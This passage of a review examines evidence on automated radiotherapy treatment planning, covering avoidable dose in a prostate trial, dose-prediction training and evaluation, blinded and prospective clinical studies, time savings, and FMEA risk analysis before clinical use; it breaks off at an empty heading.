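### Avoidable risk in a prostate trial

Moore, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Unnecessary Normal Tissue Complication Risks due to Suboptimal Planning*, made such an estimate for plans that patients had received. The plans came from RTOG 0126, a trial that compared high-dose with standard-dose radiotherapy for prostate cancer and enrolled 1,532 men at 88 institutions between 2004 and 2010. Moore and colleagues analysed 219 men who had intensity-modulated treatment to 79.2 Gy, and estimated how much less radiation the rectum could have received.

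They predicted each man's achievable DVH with a knowledge-based model. They trained a first version on 20 good plans from their own hospital in San Diego and used it to help find the 22 trial plans with the least avoidable risk. They then trained a second version on those 22 and applied it to all 219 men. The benchmark was therefore the best tenth of the trial's own plans, a demanding standard but one that ordinary clinics had met.

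To turn doses into risks, they used a standard formula, the Lyman-Kutcher-Burman model:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \Big(\sum_i v_i\, D_i^{1/n}\Big)^{n}, \qquad \text{risk} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D_{\text{eff}} - TD_{50}}{m\, TD_{50}}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the share of the rectum that receives dose $D_i$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $TD_{50}$, the effective dose at which half of patients develop a late complication of grade 2 or worse, is 76.9 Gy. The other constants are $n = 0.09$ and $m = 0.13$. Because $1/n$ is about 11, the parts of the rectum that receive the highest doses dominate the sum. A planner who lowers the effective dose from 68 Gy to 65 Gy reduces the risk from about 19% to about 12%.

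On average, the men's actual plans carried a risk 4.7 percentage points higher than the benchmark. The excess was at least 5 points for 94 men (42.9%) and at least 10 points for 20 men (9.1%). For comparison, complications in the trial's high-dose arm were 7 points less common with intensity-modulated treatment than with the older technique it was replacing. Many of the weaker plans met the trial's limits for the rectum. Those limits were the same for every patient, so in a man with favourable anatomy a planner could meet them and stop well short of the best plan possible. The excess was smallest among the men whose anatomy put them at the highest risk, perhaps because their planners had to keep improving the plans to meet the limits.

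Moore and colleagues then replanned 30 of the cases: the ten with the lowest excess, the ten with the highest and ten at random. They kept the target coverage the same and achieved the predicted sparing in all but one. Even the ten plans that had looked best improved. The dose inside the target became less even, though it stayed within the trial's tolerance. Some physicians would object to the less even dose, so part of the apparent shortfall may reflect preference. The researchers had already excluded six men whose plans underdosed the target, probably deliberately, to protect the rectum in five cases and the base of the penis in one.

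The harm is mostly calculated rather than observed. Among men with a low unavoidable risk, 10 of the 73 with poorer plans had complications, compared with 6 of the 73 with better plans. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Three of the researchers, including Moore, had grants, consulting work and licensing agreements with Varian, which sells knowledge-based planning. Still, the replanned cases show that better plans for the rectum existed.

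### Poor plans and survival

In TROG 02.02, an international trial of chemotherapy and radiotherapy for advanced head-and-neck cancer, a committee reviewed the plans after treatment and found that a quarter did not comply with the protocol. In 12% of all patients, it judged the faults serious enough to threaten control of the tumour. Among patients who had received at least 60 Gy, two-year survival was 50% for the 87 with such faults and 70% for the 502 whose plans had complied from the start. The share free of recurrence in the head and neck after two years was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

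Jafar and Jia cite these gaps as the harm done by suboptimal plans, but plan quality may not explain all of the difference, because patients were not randomly assigned to good or bad plans. Serious faults occurred in 29.8% of patients at centres that enrolled fewer than five people, compared with 5.4% at centres that enrolled twenty or more, and small centres may also have differed in other aspects of care.

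A faulty plan in a trial review may also have started with a faulty outline. *Radiotherapy quality assurance of the prospective randomised EORTC-1219/DAHANCA-29 trial* (Alyamani, Abrunhosa-Branquinho and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent head-and-neck trial in which reviewers judged outlines and dose separately. Of 147 cases that centres submitted for early review, 45 (31%) failed at first because of their outlines. Once the outlines were acceptable, only 6 of 136 (4%) failed because of the dose. If the mix in TROG 02.02 was similar, much of the damage came from contouring, and a planning model would have reproduced it by planning an accurate dose to the wrong volume. The 4% is also a poor measure of avoidable dose, because these reviewers were checking compliance with limits, as in the prostate trial.

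Not every deviation affects the outcome. *Protocol compliance in a multicentric phase III trial investigating scheduled adaptive radiotherapy* (de Leeuw, Giralt and colleagues, 2024) found no significant link between adherence to an experimental head-and-neck treatment and tumour control. That trial had only 221 patients, and the deviations concerned a new technique. A plan that badly underdoses a tumour probably does cause deaths. A few unnecessary gray to a healthy organ could plausibly cause harm, but the evidence comes mainly from risk models.

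### What a model learns from plans that disagree

The training data usually contain only the delivered plan for each past patient, so the model has to produce a single answer for similar patients whose physicians made different choices.

Return to plans A and B, and suppose that for a certain anatomy half of the training plans look like A and half like B. If training penalises the squared error, the average penalty for predicting a dose $x$ to the left parotid is

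$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-20)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-30)^2 = (x-25)^2 + 25$$

The expected penalty for the left gland is smallest at 25 Gy, and the same is true for the right gland. The model therefore predicts 25 Gy for each, a plan that no physician in the data chose. Its expected penalty across both glands is 50. A model that always predicted plan A would have an expected penalty of 100, even though A is a good plan. Training pushes the model away from real plans and towards their average.

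Penalising the absolute error changes the result but doesn't solve the problem. With an even split, any value between 20 and 30 Gy scores the same. With a 60–40 split in favour of A, the best prediction is A, and the minority's preference has no effect on it.

The average may be physically possible. A clinic could deliver plan A in half of the sessions and plan B in the other half, giving each gland 25 Gy. But a physician may have spared the left gland because, for instance, the tumour meant the right one could not be saved. For that patient, 5 Gy more to the left gland is simply worse. Dose mimicking can then carry the compromise into the finished plan, since the optimiser's objective does not directly favour doses below 25 Gy.

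The average also includes plans that fell short of what was achievable. If some training plans resemble plan C, the predicted dose to both glands rises, and the model cannot distinguish a poor plan from a third preference. Models with adjustable preferences, such as the diffusion model of Boyer-Chammard and colleagues, can produce more than one compromise, but they still learn what is achievable from the same past plans.

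### Matching a past plan is a weak test

Researchers usually grade a dose predictor by how closely it matches the delivered plan, which treats that plan as the right answer. A model that predicts B for a patient who received A is marked 10 Gy wrong for each gland, although B was equally valid. A model that predicts an achievable dose 5 Gy lower for an organ gets the same penalty as one that predicts a dose 5 Gy higher.

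Averaging the error over the whole body also hides problems, because most voxels lie in tissue with no dose limit. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues compared six dose predictors on the same patients. One of them, DCNN, had a median error of 1.40 Gy per voxel, compared with 1.50 Gy for DoseDiff, so it would be the better choice of the two on that measure alone. But DCNN's predictions for the near-minimum dose to the target were typically 2.43 Gy too low, while DoseDiff's were within about a third of a gray.

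OpenKBP-Opt, which compared 76 pipelines in 2022, found a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.62 between prediction accuracy and plan quality. Squaring the correlation shows that the ranking by accuracy accounts for about 25% to 38% of the variation in the ranking by plan quality. Clinics can therefore reasonably use accuracy to weed out bad predictors, but not to determine which of two decent systems will make better plans.

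### What the public datasets leave out

Most groups train on private plans, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenKBP, the earlier of two public collections meant to help, has 340 head-and-neck plans, all with the same three prescription levels (70, 63 and 56 Gy). According to *Automating RT Planning at Scale* (Gao, Diallo and colleagues, 2025), OpenKBP's organisers changed the original targets and prescriptions to make the data uniform. A model trained only on these plans cannot learn how the dose should change with the prescription. When Boyer-Chammard and colleagues tested older models on their own patients, they had to add the prescription as an input to several of the models.

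Gao and colleagues, most of whom work for Siemens Healthineers or its subsidiary Varian, built the larger collection for a 2025 competition called GDP-HMM. The collection has 3,730 plans for 1,622 patients with head-and-neck or lung cancer. Software made all the plans. It took the scans, targets and prescriptions from clinical data, outlined the organs with AI, and ran Eclipse repeatedly, adjusting the objectives until the plan's score on a fixed scorecard stopped improving. Each plan took six minutes to an hour.

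This removes the noise of human planning, and Gao and colleagues say it "eliminates human bias". But it replaces many people's preferences with those of whoever wrote the scorecard, and there is only one scorecard per tumour site. Most patients have two or three plans, but these differ in beam technique, not in what a physician wanted to protect. A model trained on the collection therefore cannot learn that two physicians might reasonably disagree, which Gao and colleagues list among its limits. They also do not claim their plans are better than the clinical ones, because the two sets followed different guidelines. Their plans also had no clinical approval.

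Results on such uniform plans may not carry over to a clinic. A common index of unevenness in the target dose has a median of 4.3 percentage points in the GDP-HMM head-and-neck plans that Boyer-Chammard and colleagues used, and 7.7 in their own clinical plans. The ranking of models also depends on the measure. The competition's winner had a lower error per voxel than Boyer-Chammard and colleagues' diffusion model (1.23 against 1.57 Gy), but a higher error on the DVH values that clinicians look at (1.03 against 0.88 Gy). Most of the winner's advantage lay in tissue without dose limits, where the dose depends largely on the beam angles. The winner received these angles as an input, but the diffusion model did not.

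### A blinded review of automated and delivered plans

The diffusion model, LaDose, has also had a test that doesn't treat past plans as the right answer. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues collected 900 head-and-neck plans that five centres in three countries delivered between 2018 and 2025, with prescriptions from 50 to 70 Gy. They used 753 to train the model, 71 to tune it and 76 to test it. The median error of 1.18 Gy, or 1.4–1.8% of the prescription, comes from those 76 plans.

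The review used 30 test patients drawn at random from those treated since 2020. For 15 of them, the reviewers saw the plan the patient had received, and for the other 15, a new plan made by LaDose and a commercial optimiser. Three senior oncologists and a senior physicist each rated 20 of the 30 plans without knowing where they came from. A plan passed only if every reviewer assigned to it called it acceptable as is.

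| Result | Automated plans | Delivered plans |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as is to all assigned reviewers | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| At least one reviewer wanted a new plan | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| All reviewers gave the same rating | 13 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

(The last row leaves out plans that only one person rated.)

The figure for the delivered plans is surprising, since physicians had approved all 15 and treated patients with them. The strict rule partly explains it, because one objection was enough to fail a plan and each plan had 2.7 ratings on average. If the reviewers judged independently and each accepted a delivered plan 36% of the time, only about one plan in fifteen would satisfy all of its reviewers. But even 36% is low. The reviewers probably applied their own hospitals' standards to plans that followed another hospital's protocol, so the review measured disagreement among experts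 as well as the quality of the software.

When the researchers compared both kinds of plan for all 30 patients, the automated plans did spare most organs better and gave the target a more even dose. But the comparison also favoured them, because the researchers recalculated the delivered plans with the dose algorithm that the automated optimiser had used. Plans optimised for one algorithm can look a little worse under another, and this could affect only the delivered plans. The automated plans also all used the same two arcs and were recognisably even, so an attentive reviewer might have guessed which they were.

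With only fifteen plans in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the automated plans' pass rate runs from 70 to 99%, so the true rate of plans needing edits could be nearly one in three. The two groups also had different patients, and one may have had harder cases by chance.

Therapanacea, a company in Paris, funded the work and took part in the design, analysis, writing and decision to publish. The lead author and two colleagues work there, one of them with a financial stake, and a patent application is pending. The researchers do not have permission to share the clinical data, so nobody outside can repeat the analysis. The result may still be right, but a hospital should want independent researchers to reproduce it, preferably with both plans for each patient.

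If the result does hold, it counts against the usual practice of grading predictors by how closely they match the delivered doses. A perfect predictor would have reproduced those doses, and the reviewers objected to nearly all of the delivered plans. LaDose came close to this. Its predicted mean dose to the parotids was typically about 0.5 Gy below the delivered dose, but the reduction in the finished plans was several times larger, so most of the improvement probably came from the optimiser. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues make their claim only for the system as a whole.

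### Does automation narrow the differences?

Supporters of automation reply that variation between planners is a reason to automate, and some evidence supports them. In *A study on inter‐planner plan quality variability*, Lee, Wieczorek and colleagues had a senior planner, a junior planner and a novice plan treatments for single brain lesions on the Gamma Knife, a machine that focuses many small beams on one point. Planning by hand, the senior planner beat the clinical plans, the junior roughly matched them and the novice did worse. With an automatic optimiser, all three matched or beat the clinical plans and worked faster. Experience still had a small effect, because the planners had to choose the optimiser's settings. *Three IMRT advanced planning tools*, which compares three systems on 20 cases at three institutions, also reports less variation than with manual planning.

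Three planners and 20 cases make a small sample, but the effect is believable because software given the same inputs and settings will usually return much the same plan. Whether this consistency helps patients depends on how good the plans are. Suppose a clinic had trained a model on all 219 plans from the prostate trial. The model would probably have spared the 20 men with the worst plans much of their excess risk. But it would also have built roughly the average excess, 4.7 points, into every new plan, including those that a good planner would have done better by hand. Training only on the best tenth of the plans, as Moore and colleagues did, avoids most of this excess. It leaves 22 examples, which was enough for their simple statistical model but is far too few for a deep network that predicts the dose in every voxel.

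## What happened when automated plans were tried on real patients

Most published results on automated planning are acceptance rates, mostly between 85 and 95%. These rates are hard to compare because the studies differ in design and in what counts as acceptable.

### Four designs and one elastic word

Retrospective replanning is the easiest kind of study to run. Researchers take patients whose treatment is over, run the software on their old scans and outlines, and compare the new plans with the ones the clinic delivered. Hazell, Bzdusek and colleagues did this with 26 plans from Odense, Denmark, in *Automatic planning of head and neck treatment plans* (2016). The method puts nobody at risk, but researchers can pick the cases and take as long as they like to get the software working, whereas the person who made the delivered plan had a deadline.

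In a blinded comparison, physicians judge plans without knowing whether a person or software made them. In some studies, reviewers see both plans for a patient side by side, which makes small differences obvious. In others they see only one, as in the study by Boyer-Chammard and colleagues, who wanted to keep reviewers from guessing a plan's origin by comparing. This is closer to routine work, where a physician receives a single plan and decides whether it is acceptable.

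Prospective studies run the software on new patients as they arrive, preferably on every eligible one, which makes it harder to leave out difficult cases. Some of these studies create an automated plan but don't treat the patient with it. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get an automated plan, and researchers follow both groups. Only randomised trials can reliably show whether automated planning changes side effects or survival, and very few have been done.

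Studies define an "acceptable" plan differently. The strictest definition requires that a physician would treat the patient with the plan exactly as the software made it. Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026) were slightly more lenient in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*. They called a plan acceptable if a physician could approve it despite preferring small changes, and unacceptable only if it might harm the outcome. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* uses a much looser definition. It describes software for planning radioactive implants with 90% acceptable plans, but 60% needed minor changes and the other 30% needed major ones, so none would have met the strictest definition.

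Even a strict acceptance rate shows only that plans are good enough, so in the more informative studies physicians also say which of two plans they would choose.

### Reviews of plans for past patients

Early results for head-and-neck cancer favored automated plans. Hansen, one of Hazell's co-authors, later reported with other colleagues that oncologists chose the automated plan for 29 of 30 patients. In 2021, Olanrewaju and colleagues published a blinded test of the Radiation Planning Assistant in which 14 specialists reviewed plans for 50 patients. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* reports that they rated 88% of the automated plans and 78% of the delivered plans as usable. They preferred the automated plan or had no preference in 72% of cases, and preferred the delivered plan or had no preference in 52%. Both figures include the roughly 24% of cases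 with no preference, so the reviewers preferred the automated plan about 48% of the time and the delivered one about 28% of the time.

Stanford University ran a similar test before it introduced its planning script in 2020. Five physicians reviewed an automated and a manual plan for each of ten patients. They found the automated plans acceptable 94% of the time and the manual plans 86% of the time. Most of them preferred the automated plan for seven patients and the manual plan for two, and their preferences were tied for one.

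In these studies, reviewers rejected 14 to 22% of the human-made plans used to treat patients, even though physicians had already approved them. An acceptance rate for software therefore means little without the rate for human plans. For example, an 88% acceptance rate for software is good if reviewers accept only 80% of human plans.

A system that does well on average can still fail for some patients. Jaworski and colleagues tested another head-and-neck planner on 52 past cases. Reviewers considered 86% of the plans safe to use, wanted minor revisions in 10%, and major revisions or a new plan in 4%. Every plan for the oropharynx, larynx and hypopharynx passed. Most of the more serious objections were to plans for cancers of the nasal sinuses, nasopharynx and skin, so a hospital that treats many of these should expect less than 86% of its plans to be judged safe to use.

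For breast cancer, Bakx and colleagues reported in 2023 that 37 of 50 automated plans met every clinical goal, and that small edits raised the share to 86%. *A multi-centre evaluation of deep learning based radiotherapy planning* (2025) found that a breast-planning model with its initial settings produced fewer plans that met the clinical goals than ordinary planning did. After the researchers tuned the settings on patient data from four hospitals, the automated plans matched the clinical ones. A hospital that buys such a product should ask which settings produced the published results and whether it will receive the same ones.

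Clinics have sometimes started using a model after very little testing. *Clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated left breast simultaneous integrated boost radiotherapy* (Zeverino, Piccolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained at Lausanne University Hospital on 80 manual dose distributions, which the team had first revised. The team validated the model on ten patients and then used it to plan 17 treatments. A test on ten patients would reveal a fault that affects every plan, but about 60% of the time it would miss one that affects one patient in twenty.

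### When the physician's choice decides the treatment

In all of these reviews, the physicians knew that their answers would not affect anyone's treatment. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues tested what physicians choose when their answers do affect treatment, in a prostate cancer study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. For each new patient, their software found the most similar cases among 99 men treated at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto and inferred a plan from theirs. According to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a statement from UHN, the hospital's parent network, the treating oncologists saw an AI plan and a human plan for each patient without labels, judged both by the same criteria and picked one. The first 50 patients had already finished treatment, but the next 50 were about to start and received the plan the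 oncologist picked.

Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* gives the acceptance and selection rates. UroToday's *ASTRO 2022*, which covers a later talk by team member and oncologist Alejandro Berlin, adds how often the oncologists picked the AI plan when it was better.

| | Treatment already finished | Treatment about to start |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan clinically acceptable | 92% | 86% |
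| AI plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
| AI plan chosen when it was the better plan | 92% | 71% |

The AI plans were about as good in real use as in the simulation. They were the better plans for about 80% of patients in both phases, and the small drop in acceptability could easily be chance. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* reports that plans were judged better based on measurements and a consensus review. The figures in the table imply that oncologists passed over a better AI plan for about 6% of patients in the simulation and about 23% in real use.

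With 50 patients in each phase, the true drop in how often oncologists chose the automated plan could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 percentage points. Seven oncologists took part in the simulation and nine in the real phase, so one or two sceptics could account for some of the drop. Even in the real phase, oncologists chose the automated plan 61% of the time, more than the 50% expected if they had no preference.

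McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a change in the "perception and preference of the treating physician". Thomas Purdie, the senior researcher, explained more concretely in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians went back to the kind they had used before. His explanation fits less well in cases where the AI plan was clearly better.

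Even in a blinded comparison, an oncologist who has approved hundreds of plans from the same few colleagues will notice one that looks different. According to Berlin, the oncologists tended to believe that a human had made the plan they chose, even when the software had made it. This suggests that some of them were trying to pick the human plan and guessed wrong.

This caution may be rational. Oncologists have seen how many earlier patients fared after familiar plans, but they have no such experience with the new kind. The treating physician may also know of an old operation or a bowel disease that makes a certain trade-off worse for this patient, which a scoring system would miss. Blame probably matters too, and physicians don't face it in a simulation. If a patient develops a complication after an ordinary plan, colleagues will see a known risk of treatment, but after an unusual plan they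 may ask why the physician chose it.

The reluctance seems to fade with experience. After the study, the hospital made both kinds of plan for more than 100 more patients, and oncologists chose the AI plan for about 80% of them. By then the team had spent six months building the software and over two years persuading colleagues to accept it. The team also kept refining the system and showing oncologists the results. A clinic that installs a finished product without that groundwork would probably see an acceptance rate nearer 61%, at least at first. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties for related technology from RaySearch, which makes planning software.

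### Automating the outlines as well

Neugebauer and colleagues ran a comparable test in Heidelberg, but their software also drew the outlines. They enrolled 22 consecutive men with prostate cancer in 2024, excluding those with hip replacements or certain earlier prostate procedures. For each man, staff made a plan in the usual way. A script then made a second plan from the CT scan alone, using commercial RaySearch models for the outlines and the dose. An oncologist who had not outlined the target compared the two plans without knowing how each was made and chose one for treatment.

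The oncologists found 19 of the automated plans (86%) and 21 of the conventional ones (95%) acceptable. They chose the conventional plan for eleven men and the automated plan for four, called the two equivalent for six, and rejected both for one. With so few patients, the true acceptance rate for the automated plans could be as low as 67% or as high as 95%, and the split of eleven to four could be due to chance.

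The main objection was to the software's target outlines, which were consistently smaller than the physicians' (median volume 54 cm³ against 68 cm³) and sometimes stopped too soon at the lower end. Part of the difference may be because the physicians also had MRI scans for ten of the men. Oncologists rated target coverage as good in all 22 automated plans and in 19 of the conventional ones, but each plan had its own target, and a smaller target is easier to cover. The coverage figure also doesn't account for any part of the tumour left outside the outline.

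In the three rejected automated plans, the software's target overlapped an organ at risk, and the planning model had not been set up for such cases. Neugebauer and colleagues attribute the rejections mainly to the outlines. This seems to understate the planning model's role slightly, since a human planner who met the same overlap would have looked for a compromise or asked the physician. In one of the three cases, though, the oncologist also rejected the conventional plan, because it did not spare the organs enough.

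The Heidelberg and Toronto results therefore point to different problems. In Toronto, where people drew the outlines, the oncologists became more hesitant about plans that were mostly better, whereas in Heidelberg they had good reason to prefer the human version. A hospital comparing acceptance rates needs to know who drew the outlines, because a planning model that does well with a physician's outlines may do worse with its own vendor's automatic ones.

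### The larger studies of 2026

The ARCHERY trial tested the Radiation Planning Assistant at six public hospitals in four countries. According to University College London's announcement, carried by ecancer, the software planned treatment to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancers and 85% of prostate cancers. The team presented these figures at a European congress in Stockholm, and King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) describes them as "pre-publication results". Results for head-and-neck cancer were due later in the year, but neither these nor a full paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

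No patient in ARCHERY received an AI plan. Every hospital treated its patients with the plan its own staff had made, so there was nothing to follow up, according to the trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022). A case passed if the software's outlines agreed with international guidelines and the dose stayed within preset limits. The trial gives useful evidence of how often the software meets a standard at hospitals far from where it was built, but not of whether the local physicians would have chosen the AI plan.

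In July 2025, five months before enrolment ended, the team redefined this measure. Under the original definition, reviewers were to grade the outlines on a preset scale. The team also excluded patients with metal implants in the treated area, so the results provide little evidence about men with a hip replacement. There may be good reasons for both changes, but the team will need to explain them in the published paper.

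Aggarwal, Court and colleagues published the protocol, *ARCHERY* (2023), two years earlier; Court also leads the software project. They planned for 330 patients with each type of cancer and expected 95% of the plans to be acceptable. The cervical cancer plans met that expectation, but only 85% of the prostate cancer plans were acceptable. If about 330 men took part, roughly 50 would have needed corrected outlines or a different plan. The announcement calls 85% suitable for routine use, which is reasonable only for a hospital that can recognise the other 15% and has someone to replan them.

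Patients in Guangzhou received AI plans within minutes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma*, used a machine that combines a CT scanner with a linear accelerator, so staff can scan, outline, plan and treat in one session. They trained their model on 890 patients from their own centre and first tested it on 245 past cases, 120 of them from four other centres.

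Overall, the AI plans were about as good as the manual ones without retraining for each centre, but the balance between covering the target and sparing organs differed between centres. At one outside centre, the planners habitually protected the organs, even when that meant covering the target somewhat less well. The AI plans there covered the target better but gave significantly more dose to the parotids and several other organs. At another, the AI plans spared most organs better but covered the target slightly less well. A clinic that adopts a model from elsewhere may therefore change its treatment policy unintentionally.

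The team then enrolled 242 consecutive patients scheduled for the single-session treatment between 2022 and 2024. Five dropped out because of slow outlining, software crashes or a network failure. The first plan was accepted for 225 of the other 237 (94.9%). The ecancer article *Real time AI based radiotherapy planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* defines acceptance as approval by the senior oncologist without manual editing. The remaining twelve needed another run, seven because the target received too much dose, three because an organ exceeded its dose limit, and two because the outlines needed small corrections.

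The plans covered the targets well and kept the average dose to the brainstem and spinal cord within the limits. But the mean dose was 31.4 Gy to the parotid salivary glands, where the goal was under 30 Gy, and 51.5 Gy to the submandibular glands, where the goal was under 35 Gy. In an earlier test on 20 patients, the team had counted a plan as accepted only if it met all of the clinic's limits, which many of the 225 plans would have failed to do.

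These glands lie close to the tumour, so perhaps no plan could have spared them more, but there were no manual plans for the same patients to compare against. The oncologist had to decide while the patient was waiting on the treatment machine, which must make it tempting to approve a merely adequate plan. All the patients were fit enough for normal daily activity. Some of the researchers work for United Imaging, which makes the machine.

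*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, the study of Stanford's script, covers two groups of 500 patients. Staff planned the first group by hand between January 2017 and March 2020, and used the script for the second, up to March 2023. The script's method builds on a neural network that predicts the dose, so it is more than a set of fixed rules. The table compares how much the script reduced the dose in the ten test patients with the difference between the two large groups.

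| Reduction in dose with automated planning | 10 test patients | 500 against 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem, maximum | 5.1 Gy | 3.6 Gy |
| Spinal cord, maximum | 2.9 Gy | 2.1 Gy |
| Parotid on the tumour side, mean | 4.8 Gy | 3.9 Gy |
| Parotid on the other side, mean | 2.2 Gy | 1.5 Gy |
| Pharynx, mean | 2.0 Gy | 1.0 Gy |

The dose reductions shrank by between a fifth and a half, and the one for the pharynx could now be due to chance. Ten patients are too few to measure such differences precisely, so some of this change may not be real. The test compared both plans for the same patient, whereas the large groups contained different people. The second group had fewer cancers of the oropharynx and more of the mouth and salivary glands, though this difference could also be due to chance. Outlining habits and staff may also have changed over the six years.

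Dosimetrists adjusted some of the 500 automated plans by hand, and the researchers do not report how many. The results therefore reflect both the script and the manual corrections, and the researchers warn against reading them as a direct comparison. Still, doses were lower in organ after organ while target coverage stayed the same, so the script probably contributed to the improvement.

### How much time the software saves

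In Toronto, the median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47. According to UroToday, the planning work itself took about 60 minutes by hand and about 10 with AI, so faster planning work accounts for less than one of the 71 hours saved. Most of the rest was presumably time the case spent waiting for someone to become free. A department without a backlog would save much less.

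Neugebauer and colleagues report that automation cut the time needed to prepare a prostate treatment from 87 minutes to 9. The 87 minutes include 20 for outlining organs, 37 for the physician to check the outlines and draw the target, and 31 for planning. The 9 minutes exclude outlining by hand the structures the software did not cover, which eight of the 22 men needed because their bowel lay close to the target. A physician must still review the result. A clinic that automated only the planning would save at most about half an hour per patient.

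Published times often cover only part of the work. Wang and colleagues report 3.5 minutes for generating a plan, but outlining, setting priorities and calculating the dose brought the median to just under six minutes, and one case took 17.5. A graphics processor cuts the Stanford script's optimisation time from just under an hour to 15 to 20 minutes, and planners can do other work while it runs. According to ARCHERY's announcement, its software cuts planning from many hours, spread over several weeks, to just over an hour. Someone still had to outline the visible tumour by hand before uploading the scan, according to the trial's ISRCTN entry. The trial also recorded costs and the number and grade of staff at each step. Once the team publishes these data, they will be more useful to a hospital manager than the announced time.

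Patients in Guangzhou clearly can start treatment sooner, because a single session replaces a wait that Wang and colleagues put at two to four weeks in ordinary practice. But the clinic also needed a special machine, an earlier MRI scan, and a physician and physicist on hand during the session. None of the other studies reports how many days earlier patients began treatment.

### Side effects, tumour control and randomised trials

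None of these studies shows that automated planning reduces side effects or controls more tumours. The Stanford study did not collect toxicity data, and ARCHERY could not. The reports from Heidelberg and Guangzhou cover the plans and their delivery, not what happened to the patients afterwards. A lower dose to the parotid glands very probably means less dry mouth for some people, but it is unknown how many would notice a difference of 1.5 Gy.

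Outcome data are scarce partly because trials would need many patients. If better plans for prostate cancer reduced late rectal complications from 19% to 12%, a trial would need about 415 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the reduction were from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 in each group. By the time late complications appeared, the manufacturer might well have replaced the software.

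Randomised trials have so far been small. Nicolae and colleagues randomised 41 men due to have radioactive seeds implanted in the prostate, a different treatment with its own planning software. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* reports that average planning time fell from 43 minutes to 2.4 minutes, and that staff modified about the same share of plans in both groups. The trial was far too small to detect a difference in cure or side effects.

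*Beyond Standard Radiotherapy* finds few registered randomised trials of AI in radiotherapy for head-and-neck cancer. It describes one study, still under way (NCT05979883), that compares machine-learning-assisted planning with standard planning and measures acute side effects and patients' own reports. Acute effects such as a sore mouth appear within weeks, so such a trial can finish while the software is still in use. Learning about late injuries, such as permanent dry mouth or jaw damage, will take much longer.

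## Analysing the risks and testing the system before first use

A clinic can't learn from published trials how a planning system will perform with its own patients, scanners and staff, so it has to find out before using the system to treat anyone. It first defines which patients the system may plan for, lists what can go wrong and chooses a safeguard against each fault. Then it tests the system against written acceptance limits, and named people approve it or send it back.

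### Defining the permitted use

A useful definition of the system's intended use names the disease site, the prescriptions, the treatment machine and technique, and the type of scan. The manufacturer's regulatory clearance limits what the definition can include. The Radiation Planning Assistant, the MD Anderson system that ARCHERY tested, is cleared for external photon beam treatment of head and neck, cervical and breast cancer and of brain metastases, according to Innolitics' *Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA)* (2023), a copy of the FDA summary. A clinic's own definition should usually be narrower. For example, a hypothetical clinic might specify prostate cancer without pelvic nodes, treated with 60 Gy in 20 sessions, using two arcs on either of its two matched machines, in patients without a hip replacement.

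Somebody has to enforce each exclusion. A tick-box for implants or earlier radiotherapy works only if the user fills it in correctly. Some limits depend on the anatomy and can be checked only after the target and organs are outlined. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, suggest that cases with a large overlap between target and organ should automatically go to a physician. Such a rule might have flagged the three automated plans that oncologists rejected in Heidelberg, since the target overlapped an organ at risk in all three.

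### Scoring what can go wrong

Most clinics that analyse risks formally use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which began in the military and industry. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) adapted it for radiotherapy in its 2016 Task Group 100 report (TG-100). *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 published hazard analyses of X-ray treatments, three quarters of which used FMEA.

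The team begins by drawing a map of the process, from the scan to the approved plan. For each step it asks what could go wrong, why, and what would happen to the patient. It then gives each fault three scores from 1 to 10, for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detectability ($D$). The last name is misleading, because a high score means that the fault is hard to detect. The product is the risk priority number:

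$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

In a hypothetical example, a team assesses the risk that a user selects the wrong prescription level. It scores severity at 8, occurrence at 3 and detectability at 6, which multiply to a risk priority number of 144. The clinic then installs an automatic check that compares the plan's prescription with the one in the patient's record. This lowers the detectability score to 2 and the risk priority number to 48. Users would still make the error as often, and it could do as much harm, but fewer of these errors would reach a patient.

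TG-100 ties the scores to approximate rates. An occurrence score of 3 means that the error affects about one plan in 2,000. A detectability score of 6 means that 5% of these errors go undetected, and a score of 2 means that 0.2% do. The team has therefore assumed that the new check catches 24 of every 25 errors that would otherwise have been missed. If so, the rate of wrongly treated patients falls from one in 40,000 to one in a million, although the risk priority number falls only to a third of its previous value. The scores rank faults roughly but don't measure risk. The check would also miss a wrong prescription that the physician had entered in the record, because the plan would match the record.

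There is no official risk score above which a clinic must act on a fault. Among the studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, the most common thresholds were 100 and 125. TG-100 looked at roughly the top fifth to quarter of the faults, and at any others with very high severity. A clinic that acts on every fault with a severity of 8 or more would still address the wrong prescription, even with a risk score of 48.

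### The faults that rank highest

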